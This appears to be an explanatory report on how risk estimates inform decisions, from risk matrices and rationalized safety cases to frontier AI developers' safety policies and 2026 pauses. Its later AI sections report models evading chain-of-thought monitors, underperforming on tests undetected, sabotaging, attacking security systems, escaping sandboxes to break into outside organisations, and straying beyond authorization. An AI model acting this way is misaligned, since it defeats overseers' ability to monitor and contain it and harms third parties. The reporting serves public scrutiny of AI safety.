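
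### Risk matrices

Many companies avoid exact figures by using a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood bands against severity bands. Each cell has a rating, often a colour. Several of the ASSURANCE teams used a matrix to choose which accidents to analyse in detail, and most of these teams first dropped every accident in the lowest severity band, however often it might happen.

A risk matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose "medium" likelihood means between one in 1,000 and one in 100 a year, and "medium" severity means two to ten deaths. A hazard that is medium on both scales is rated medium overall, and one that is low on one scale and medium on the other is rated low. A hazard with a one in 1,100 chance each year of killing ten people would then be rated low, and one with a one in 900 chance of killing two people would be rated medium, even though the first would cause about four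 times as many deaths a year on average.

| | Hazard X | Hazard Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 1,000 years | 1.1 (medium) | 0.9 (low) |
| Deaths per accident | 2 (medium) | 10 (medium) |
| Rating in the matrix | Medium | Low |
| Expected deaths per 1,000 years | 2.2 | 9 |

Hazard Y would kill four times as many people on average, but a company that follows the matrix would deal with X first. The two frequencies are almost the same but fall on either side of a boundary, while the fivefold difference in deaths falls within one band. Narrower bands would reduce these errors but not eliminate them. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described these problems in 2008 and showed that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when the more frequent hazards are the less severe ones, which is a common pattern.

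### Are words any better?

Officials who call a risk "low" instead of "three in a million", as critics of numerical estimates sometimes recommend, are no more certain of it, and readers have even less chance of finding out how uncertain they are. The ASSURANCE teams disagreed on what "likely event" and "catastrophic event" meant, and several changed their definitions between projects.

Loose wording also caused some of the disagreement in the figures. All the teams assessed a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank. Some took this to mean that the whole contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40 per cent of the roof would break. The teams' danger distances ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. Having to calculate a result led the teams to discover that they had interpreted the term differently.

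The seventh team counted barriers, so it produced no falsely precise frequencies. It rated the failure of the ship's unloading arm as highly improbable because more than three independent things would have to go wrong. When the other six teams used common assumptions, all of them ranked it as the most likely of the accidents they assessed. Nobody knows who was right, but Lauridsen and colleagues attribute the difference to barrier counting, which gives a weak barrier the same credit as a strong one.

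The six teams' agreement is also the best evidence that a crude estimate can be useful. They put the frequency of the arm's failure anywhere from 13 to 8,000 in a million a year, so their estimates could not show whether the plant met a limit of 100 in a million. But all six would have told an inspector with time to examine only one piece of equipment to choose the arm. The agreement is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because two teams used the same published failure rate and got the same figure. The teams also agreed less about which equipment was least likely to fail, with four naming the truck's tank and two the refrigerated tank.

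For a similar reason, a comparison between two options can be more reliable than the total risk estimate for either one. If analysts have overestimated how often a plant loses power, the error affects the estimates both with and without a new generator, so much of it cancels out when they compare the two. Siu and colleagues note that changes in core damage frequency are less sensitive to many uncertainties than the frequency itself.

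The errors do not cancel when the options depend differently on the doubtful assumption, as with the third backup pump in the earlier reactor example. Analysts can check for this by changing the assumption and ranking the options again. If the order stays the same, they can choose between the options without knowing the true frequency.

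## Are risk estimates often produced to defend a choice already made?

Post-hoc rationalization means producing or adjusting an analysis to support a choice that someone has already made. If one doubtful assumption can reverse the ranking of two options, an analyst who knows which option her employer prefers can pick the assumption that favours it. Rationalization doesn't require dishonesty, because she may check a surprising result three times and a welcome one only once, so the errors she misses mostly favour her employer.

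An honest revision of a risk estimate can look to outsiders like an attempt to defend a choice already made, because in both cases the estimate changes and then agrees with the decision. Some signs help tell the two apart, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis starts after the choice | It cannot have informed the choice | The owner of an old plant can only assess what already exists |
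| Alternatives are missing | Nobody can see whether another option was better | The law may allow only one option |
| Every revision moves the estimate the same way | Ordinary mistakes should fall on both sides | Engineers may have improved the design between versions |
| No result would have changed the decision | The estimate cannot have mattered | The case may be too clear for any plausible figure to overturn |

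*Consumer's Guide to Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Dudley et al., 2017) advises policymakers to look for a neutral comparison of reasonable alternatives. The Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* argues that agencies should finish that comparison before they write a proposed rule. An employer who makes a reverse ALARP argument, that the saving from dropping a protection justifies the added risk, has probably chosen the protection before anyone calculates the saving. But an assessment written after a decision can describe a judgement made before it, as the NRC said of the one it wrote a year after the Davis-Besse decision.

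The value of a favourable estimate depends on whether the analysts could have produced an unfavourable one. Suppose one system in ten is dangerous. If a careful team approves 95 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of dangerous ones, a system it approves has about a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. A team that has already made up its mind might approve the same share of safe systems but 90 per cent of dangerous ones. A system it approves has a 9.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, even though its report could look exactly like the careful team's.

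### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a safety case for the fleet (a written argument, with evidence, that the aircraft was safe enough to fly). According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the defence company BAE Systems and a ministry team drew it up, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

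The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, calls it a "lamentable job" that missed the key dangers. He blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, design flaws dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part in the loss, so the fleet had flown with all three for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began in 2001. Earlier incidents should also have alerted the people responsible.

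The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod came decades after the decision to fly the aircraft, but Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful one would still have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss, in a passage that Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces. The actual safety case was useless because the people preparing it expected to find the aircraft safe. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so.

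Rationalization is only part of the explanation. Haddon-Cave also blamed incompetence, and a careless team can overlook a hazard without wanting any particular answer. In a later speech, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he listed reorganisation and spending cuts at the ministry among the causes. Unlike the safety case team, he knew where to look for the fire, which may have made their mistakes look more obvious than they were. The episode is better evidence about how people treat a safety argument than about how they treat numbers, because the assumption that misled the team was a general belief about the aircraft.

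### The Kansas laboratory

In 2008 the US Department of Homeland Security chose Manhattan, Kansas, in cattle country, as the site of a new laboratory for dangerous animal diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads very easily among cattle and pigs. The laboratory would replace an ageing one on Plum Island, off Long Island.

GAO questioned the department's analysis of how the virus might spread. Congress ordered a risk assessment for the site and asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review it. Congress also barred the department from committing construction money until the review was complete.

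The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* found "several major shortcomings" in the 2010 assessment. The reviewers calculated a 70 per cent chance that the virus would escape and cause an outbreak during the laboratory's 50-year life. According to the Lawrence Journal-World (2010), they based this figure on the department's own numbers and thought the risk was significantly higher than the department had considered. They also warned that flaws in the department's methods might have made the risk look too low.

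Congress then ordered a second assessment and withheld the construction money again. This time, the department added up the chances of 142 events that could release the virus, including tornadoes and earthquakes. The total was about 0.11 per cent over 50 years, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012).

| | From the 2010 assessment | From the 2012 assessment |
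|---|---|---|
| Chance over 50 years | 70% | 0.11% |
| Equivalent chance per year | 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Expected loss over 50 years, if an outbreak costs $9–50 billion | $6–35 billion | $10–55 million |

The laboratory was expected to cost $1.14 billion. The revision cut the expected loss from at least five times that amount to less than a twentieth of it, which removed what could have been a decisive objection to the site.

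On a favourable reading, the department had learned something between the two assessments. The first used flawed methods, and by the second, engineers had improved the design and documented it in much more detail. The reviewers called the second assessment a "substantial improvement", according to Infection Control Today's *DHS Issues Report on Risks of Proposed Kansas Biocontainment Lab* (2012).

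The unfavourable reading is that the department had already chosen Kansas and needed a lower risk estimate to get its funding. The reviewers still found that the second assessment did not adequately describe the risks. They objected that it assumed unrealistically low rates of human error and dealt badly with failures that depend on one another, such as those with a shared cause in the pump example. KCUR's *Report Slams NBAF Risk Assessment* (2012) listed "not trustworthy" among the conclusions.

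One figure supports the criticism about human error. Ron Trewyn, a vice president at Kansas State University, which was to host the laboratory, put the risk without tornadoes and earthquakes at 0.008 per cent, according to KBIA's *N-BAF Report Cuts Risk of Pathogen Exposure* (2012). If that figure also covers 50 years, mistakes and equipment failures would release the virus about once in 625,000 years. The same virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in southern England in 2007.

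Analysts could apply the 2012 method to the 2010 design to find out how much of the fall came from the better design. NEI's analysts made a similar comparison by running the same reactor models with old and new data. If the old design also came out near 0.11 per cent, the change in method would explain almost all of the fall. The new method probably explains much of it, since the reviewers had rejected the old one, but a better method can also give a lower estimate.

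Neither assessment could show whether the Kansas site was the best place for the laboratory, because Congress had asked only about that site. Both also left out deliberate release. The government eventually built the laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas.

### The Clean Air Interstate Rule

In 2005 the EPA issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which limited power plant pollution that drifts from one eastern state into another. The law professor Wendy Wagner (2009), in *The Clean Air Interstate Rule's Regulatory Impact Analysis*, calls the agency's analysis "advocacy dressed up as policy analysis". She argues that such documents may serve mainly to promote an agency's decisions rather than test them. Critics of cost-benefit analysis often worry that economists or White House staff will use it to weaken regulation, but this analysis supported a stricter rule.

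The EPA estimated that the rule's benefits would be more than 25 times its costs. Even with half the benefits and twice the costs, the benefits would still have been about six times the costs. No plausible correction would have made the costs exceed the benefits, but that could simply mean the rule was a good idea.

A high ratio does not show that the agency chose the best version of a rule, though. Suppose one version costs $3 billion and brings benefits of $75 billion, and a stricter version costs $6 billion and brings $120 billion. The first has the better ratio, 25 against 20, but the second leaves the public $42 billion better off. An agency that wants to defend the first version can quote its ratio and not mention the stricter one.

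An analysis becomes more like advocacy when the law does not let officials base their decision on it. When the EPA tightened its air quality standard for fine particles in 2024, it could not legally consider the cost, but it opened its press release with estimates from the cost-benefit analysis, including "as much as $77" in health benefits for every dollar spent. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, defend such analyses but acknowledge that the analyses are often part of an agency's public justification and not the legal basis for its decision.

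### The dollar values that the EPA dropped

In January 2026, under President Trump, the EPA stopped publishing dollar values for the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It did so in *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a rule on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines of the kind used in power stations and some data centres. Nitrogen oxides help form both ozone and fine particles.

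The EPA still estimated the rule's costs in dollars and its emissions in tons. It listed the possible health effects without estimating how many people would suffer them, as *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* in *Issues in Science and Technology* points out. The agency did not adopt a value of zero dollars for a life, although some headlines said it had. A spokeswoman said that not monetizing the health effects was different from not considering them. But the rule's net total is the same as it would be if the agency had valued a life at zero.

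EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) gives the reasons. The agency says its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision". Analysts often multiplied each ton of pollution by a national average benefit, although the harm depends on the weather and how many people live nearby. The agency also says the effects of the remaining pollution become harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner. It promises to resume such estimates once it is "confident enough in the modeling", but does not specify the level of confidence required.

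Some of this criticism is reasonable. A national average can be badly wrong for one power station, and a press release that quotes the top of a range invites the complaint about false precision. *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026), a commentary in The Regulatory Review, agrees that the EPA's past practice tended to exaggerate the benefits of cutting fine particles, but argues that the agency should not have removed those benefits altogether.

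Hubbell and Krupnick object that the EPA had published uncertainty ranges for decades. Its software calculates ranges for the number of illnesses and their dollar value, and for deaths from fine particles the agency gave separate estimates based on two major studies. It had also shown how much of the benefit came from cleaning air that already met the national standard, the part it now doubts most. Scientific advisers had repeatedly supported these methods. Hubbell led the team that developed the software, so he has his own work to defend, but readers can check the EPA's published estimates for the ranges.

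The agency was much less worried about uncertainty in the costs. It put the cost of the rule's stricter limits at $19.4 million and discussed the uncertainty in a short paragraph. The rule also loosens the limit for some large, efficient turbines, and EPA counted their fuel savings over a 30-year life but the running costs of the stricter limits only until 2032. The last column of the table extends those running costs to 30 years.

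| Present value at a 3 per cent discount rate, $ million | As published | With running costs over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the stricter limits | 19.4 | about 63 |
| Savings from the looser limit | 53 to 106 | 53 to 106 |
| Net result | Saves 34 to 87 | Between a cost of 10 and a saving of 43 |

The true cost could be lower than either column shows, because the agency included equipment that many smaller turbines will not need. It also acknowledged leaving out later running costs. Still, its choice of period, which it mentioned only briefly, was enough to turn a possible net cost into a certain saving.

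The health effects of this rule may have been small. The agency's yearly figures imply that, compared with no new rule, total nitrogen oxide emissions from 2025 to 2032 could fall by 765 tons or rise by 220. The Biden administration's proposal would have reduced emissions by significantly more, according to the Sabin Center's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*. Without a health estimate, readers of the analysis could not tell what the public lost when the agency weakened that proposal.

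The agency also seems to have chosen its approach before analysing the rules it would apply to. HealthDay's *EPA May Stop Assessing Health Benefits When Setting Air Pollution Rules* (2026) reports that internal emails show officials planned to put similar wording into future air rules. In Random Lengths News's *When Lives Don't Count* (2026), a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice says that the proposed turbine rule gave no hint of the change, so the public had no chance to comment on it.

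During Trump's first term, the EPA left fine particles out of its main case on mercury from power plants because the rule did not target them. Under Biden, it counted them again. When it repealed the 2024 mercury limits this year, it returned to the earlier argument and put no dollar value on any health benefits, according to the National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026). Because the estimates changed with the party in power, they are poor evidence that either party based its decisions on them.

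This case looks more like rationalization than the other three, mainly because the agency applied its doubts about precision to benefits and hardly at all to costs. The practical effect may be limited, though. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) argues that the change does not rewrite the Clean Air Act, under which Congress did not make air standards depend on comparing costs with the dollar value of health. But in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, says that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore.

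### How common is it?

Nobody has measured how often officials produce an analysis to defend a decision they have already made. The economists Williams interviewed suggested it happens frequently in American agencies, though they were not a random sample.

Other studies provide only indirect evidence. Some of the analyses that agencies showed no sign of using, in Ellig and McLaughlin's scoring, may have been rationalizations, but officials could also have ignored honest ones. Hahn and Dudley found missing costs for alternatives, which could be a sign of rationalization or of haste. Risk estimates are probably often produced to defend a choice already made, but these studies do not show that this is typical.

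The famous cases don't show how often risk estimates are produced to defend a choice already made, because researchers and journalists noticed them when something had gone wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 safety cases defend a decision already made, and that 2 per cent of these end in a fatal accident, compared with 0.2 per cent of the rest. On average there would be one accident in the first group and about two in the second. Investigators would find rationalization behind about a third of the accidents, although only a twentieth of the safety cases were rationalizations. Haddon-Cave's inquiry took place because 14 people had died, and nobody has spent as much effort on the safety case of an aircraft that kept flying.

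### When a number made to persuade is useful anyway

An estimate can be useful even if the people who commissioned it only wanted support for a choice they had already made. Analysts have to write down assumptions they could otherwise leave vague, and opponents can then test them. The AEC wanted WASH-1400 to reassure the public, but its analysts estimated a much higher probability of an accident than the accepted figure.

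The Kansas laboratory is a stronger example. The reviewers could calculate the 70 per cent figure only because the department had published the numbers behind its assessment, rather than just stating that the risk was "low". The department then had to redo the assessment, and by then its engineers had improved the design. Even if officials never seriously considered another site, the calculation seems to have put pressure on them to build a safer laboratory.

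The reviewers' criticism carried weight because Congress was withholding the construction money. The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, but the process still failed to catch the fire risk. Courts do not always examine the calculations when a rule is challenged. A federal appeals court found the Clean Air Interstate Rule unlawful in 2008 for reasons unrelated to the quality of its cost-benefit analysis. Some commentators say that agencies now write these analyses mainly to help win in court. But *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* reports no earlier study of whether better analyses make a rule more likely to survive in court.

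An agency that publishes no estimate gives its opponents less to test. Outsiders can make their own. In Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, for example, Hubbell and two colleagues valued the air pollution harm from repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion. The EPA does not have to defend a figure it did not produce. But environmental groups and several states have challenged the repeal of the mercury limits in the federal appeals court in Washington, and the judges could ask why the agency did not estimate the health benefits when it already had the tools to do so.

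## What risks do frontier AI developers put numbers on, and have the numbers changed a release?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI developers, publish many measurements of what their models can do but few estimates of how likely the models are to cause serious harm. Twelve of them have written safety policies that explain how they handle severe dangers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed such policies in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they are meant to keep risks "at an acceptable level".

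Most of these policies depend on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do. A company that judges a model to have reached a threshold must add safeguards before release. OpenAI's main policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cyber attacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a goal. At that level, OpenAI requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

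Capability is only one part of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A model that can break into a power company's network but is available to only ten vetted researchers may pose less risk than a weaker model that anyone can download. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the safety practices emerging at AI companies often fit poorly with established risk management.

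### Three kinds of number

Developers' documents contain many figures, but the figures measure different things. The first example in the table is GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026.

| Kind of number | Example | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber tests | How often real attackers would succeed, and how much damage they would do |
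| Severity level | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | How likely such an incident is |
| Estimated probability of harm | A one-in-10,000 chance a year of such an incident (an invented figure) | Whether that chance is acceptable |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the refusal rate, which testers measured using jailbreaks, or prompts written to get round a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59 per cent of the same requests, so Astra complied about a fifth as often. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 51 per cent of the time with Astra and 99 per cent of the time with Sol. OpenAI also scans for abuse and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts, and an attacker who gets one answer still has to carry out the attack. Calculating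 the probability of harm from the refusal rate would require estimates of all these steps.

The severity level appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It helps define which dangers OpenAI must manage, but it does not determine whether a particular model is safe enough. Suppose one model has a one-in-100 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people, and another has a one-in-100,000 chance. An attack by either would exceed the severity level, although the first model would cause 0.6 deaths a year on average and the second 0.0006. The level applies to single incidents, so a thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each would not reach it.

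In the same document, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyber attacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It is still developing an approach for harmful manipulation, such as election interference. OpenAI gives no probabilities in the document and does not state the highest probability it would accept. A model may go ahead if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels, taking into account appropriate safety margins". OpenAI describes its cyber levels as an attempt to quantify what models can do, but defines them in words such as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

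This has the form of a decision rule, since OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell which risk estimate would stop a deployment, whereas the NRC publishes its limits on increases in core damage frequency.

### What other developers promise

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the cyber thresholds that developers had published by 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, but the wording shows how companies have approached the problem.

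| Developer | What counts as reaching the threshold | Figures included |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | None |
| Google | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None |
| Meta | It finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, at far below black-market cost | Time |
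| Magic, a smaller developer | It cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold, or gives a talented student with three months and $1 million of computing "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure | Cost, time and money |

Google's wording comes closest to a risk threshold, because "expected harm" normally means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, but Google gives a figure for neither. Magic specifies the attacker's skill, budget and deadline but describes the probability only as "a substantial chance", which readers could take to mean one in ten or one in two. For cyber misuse, xAI relied on what it called a "basic refusal policy" and planned to add thresholds based on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risks but had not specified thresholds for them.

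*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on setting a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept. Many of their thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development.

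Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for companies to state an explicit risk tolerance. A company that doesn't state one still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders have difficulty examining it. A stated tolerance also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. The second reason is stronger, because even if the figure is badly wrong, outsiders can see that a company has raised its limit from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the company promises only "acceptable" risk, it can change what it means by that without changing the wording.

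The scores deserve some caution. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and based their criteria on a framework that some of them helped write. A low score can therefore mean that a company chose a different approach. The researchers also graded documents, and a company may be more or less careful than its policy suggests.

They calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the twelve would score 75 per cent on governance, which includes audits and board oversight, but only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies can copy audit committees from banks, but there is no established method for estimating the risk of a new AI model.

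### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI combined test scores with judgement in its decisions about Astra. In early August 2026, before the model's release, staff reviewed new test results and expert assessments and decided that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this a day later, along with a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

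By September OpenAI was confident that Astra had reached the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the problems during training, so it built a new version from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than Sol on that version too, and found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

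No single score decided the matter. OpenAI says in its governance framework that some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't prove that it has reached one. The final decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Test scores work rather like the NRC's estimates after a reactor incident, which help staff decide how closely to investigate.

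This procedure has advantages over calculating the risk. OpenAI acted within about a day of its conclusion, whereas a full assessment of a nuclear plant could take two years. Its policy is to act when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, so uncertainty favours caution, as it does under the ALARP test. Any probability an analyst had to supply in August would have been a guess.

OpenAI had also fixed the threshold in advance. The definition it applied to Astra in September is almost word for word the one Jackson and colleagues printed in January. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI did not move the cyber threshold before judging Astra against it. The finding is therefore hard to dismiss as a rationalization, especially since it was inconvenient.

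The decision to release is harder to check. OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its evidence was mostly a comparison with Sol. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but zero attempts in, say, 100 tests would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, which could matter for a model that carries out millions of tasks.

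Developers look for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, also reported that when testers told Astra to evade this monitoring, it managed to underperform on tests undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage without the monitors noticing. OpenAI released the model, noting that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol overall. It took the trend towards harder-to-monitor models seriously, but did not say how much harder monitoring would have to become before it held a model back.

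OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra in November, moved further in the same direction. Its system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, reports that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitoring in some tests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger thezvi. It was also the first model OpenAI had released externally at the High level for AI self-improvement. The reviewer, who is often critical of OpenAI, doubts that the company has a plan for the loss of monitoring. Each comparison was with the previous model, so a series of tolerable declines could add up to a large one. The NRC tracks the combined effect of successive licence changes for this reason. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar concern about companies that measure their risks against those of competitors, because all of them could become less careful together.

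Reaching the Critical threshold delayed parts of the work on Astra and changed the terms of its release, but did not stop the release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber features.

### What triggered the pauses and delays

Frontier developers paused, restricted or delayed models several times in 2026. The table gives the reasons that the companies themselves offered.

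| Decision | Reason given | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer | Its agents had broken into another company, and Astra showed signs of Critical capability | Incident and capability judgement |
| OpenAI paused internal Astra work that lacked stronger controls, 7 August | It could not rule out Critical capability | Capability judgement, based on tests and experts |
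| OpenAI limited access to Astra's advanced cyber features, September | Astra had reached the Critical threshold | Capability judgement, based on tests and experts |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | An agent had reached the internet from a supposedly closed system | Incident |
| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | The model was not good enough at staying within its authority | Judgement of the model's behaviour |
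| Anthropic delayed training its next model, announced 30 November | It wanted to meet a higher safety standard | Precaution |

None of the companies gave an estimated probability of harm as the reason. Test results did contribute to the restrictions on Astra, so numbers had some effect.

The summer pause followed a July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a cyber test, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, and attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two reasons for slowing down. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August after putting new security requirements in place.

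OpenAI later tested its safeguards for public models and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. But the agents had been running without them, because the company had relied on the sandbox. A risk estimate that assumed the safeguards were always running would have been too low, as it would have been at Southall, where the train protection was switched off.

After the incident, OpenAI adopted something close to a decision rule. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The only number in the rule is a time limit. As with the NRC's colour-coded inspection findings, staff know in advance how they should respond to a signal.

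OpenAI paused training in September after another containment failure, in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot although it was supposed to have no internet access. The company noticed the problem on 20 September and restarted training on 1 October, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. During the pause, it used its own AI agents to search for weaknesses. They found flaws in almost all of the few services that OpenAI had left connected for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the flaws and cut off all internet access during training.

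Once engineers knew that nearly every remaining connection had a flaw, they had good reason to remove the connections and didn't need a probability to decide. An estimate made beforehand might have prompted somebody to ask how likely the connections were to fail, but an analyst who assumed they were secure would have missed the problem.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company cancelling a release. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work. OpenAI had published test scores for GPT-6 Astra on staying within scope and authorization, so scores probably influenced the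 decision, but it did not name a score that GPT-6.1 Astra had to reach. How a model tells users about its work is partly a matter of product quality, so it is hard to say how much of the decision was about safety.

Anthropic postponed the start of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It presented the delay as voluntary. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety or security incident had prompted it. Earlier events may still have contributed. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and by November it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

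Amodei also named a condition under which Anthropic would stop developing AI entirely. He thinks AI can be built safely, but KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as writing that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He is unusually direct in naming such a condition, but it depends on what the company's leaders believe, and outsiders could not tell how close they were to changing their minds.

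The companies may have estimates they do not publish. OpenAI says its judgement of remaining risk takes account of the scale and probability of harm, so somebody there may have written down a figure for Astra. If so, the figure could have influenced the release decision or been added to the file afterwards. This can't be determined from the public record, just as it couldn't be determined from GAO's interviews in the Davis-Besse case.

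Developers could use experience to calculate how often small incidents happen. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, or about one affected organisation for every 47,000 runs. Like pump failure rates, such counts describe events that have already happened. They are little help in estimating the probability of an attack that kills 50 people, and the rate would change with every new model and every repair to the test environment.

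### What the law requires

European and Californian law both affect what developers write in their policies. Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks (severe, large-scale ones) can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. Under the code, they estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can express the estimate in words, such as "moderate", instead of figures. They must also explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI has committed to recording the conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold, and to updating its report to the EU if it has good reason to think the explanation has failed.

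The code therefore requires more than most companies had published on their own, but each company still chooses its limit. Because the code sets no maximum probability, an official could more easily object that a company had skipped the estimate than that a risk was too high.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Like the EU code, it sets no maximum probability of harm. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because the state could more easily enforce a promise to keep the chance of a catastrophe below one in 10,000 a year than a promise to keep risk "acceptable". The fine is also small for the largest companies. Anthropic, for example, raised $81 billion when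 it went public in November.

No regulator appears to have publicly penalised a developer over a risk estimate under either system, so the meaning of these duties is still uncertain. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, a prosecutor might ask whether OpenAI had followed its own framework when it ran powerful models without their usual safeguards. The prosecutor could pursue that question without an estimate of how likely a break-in had been.

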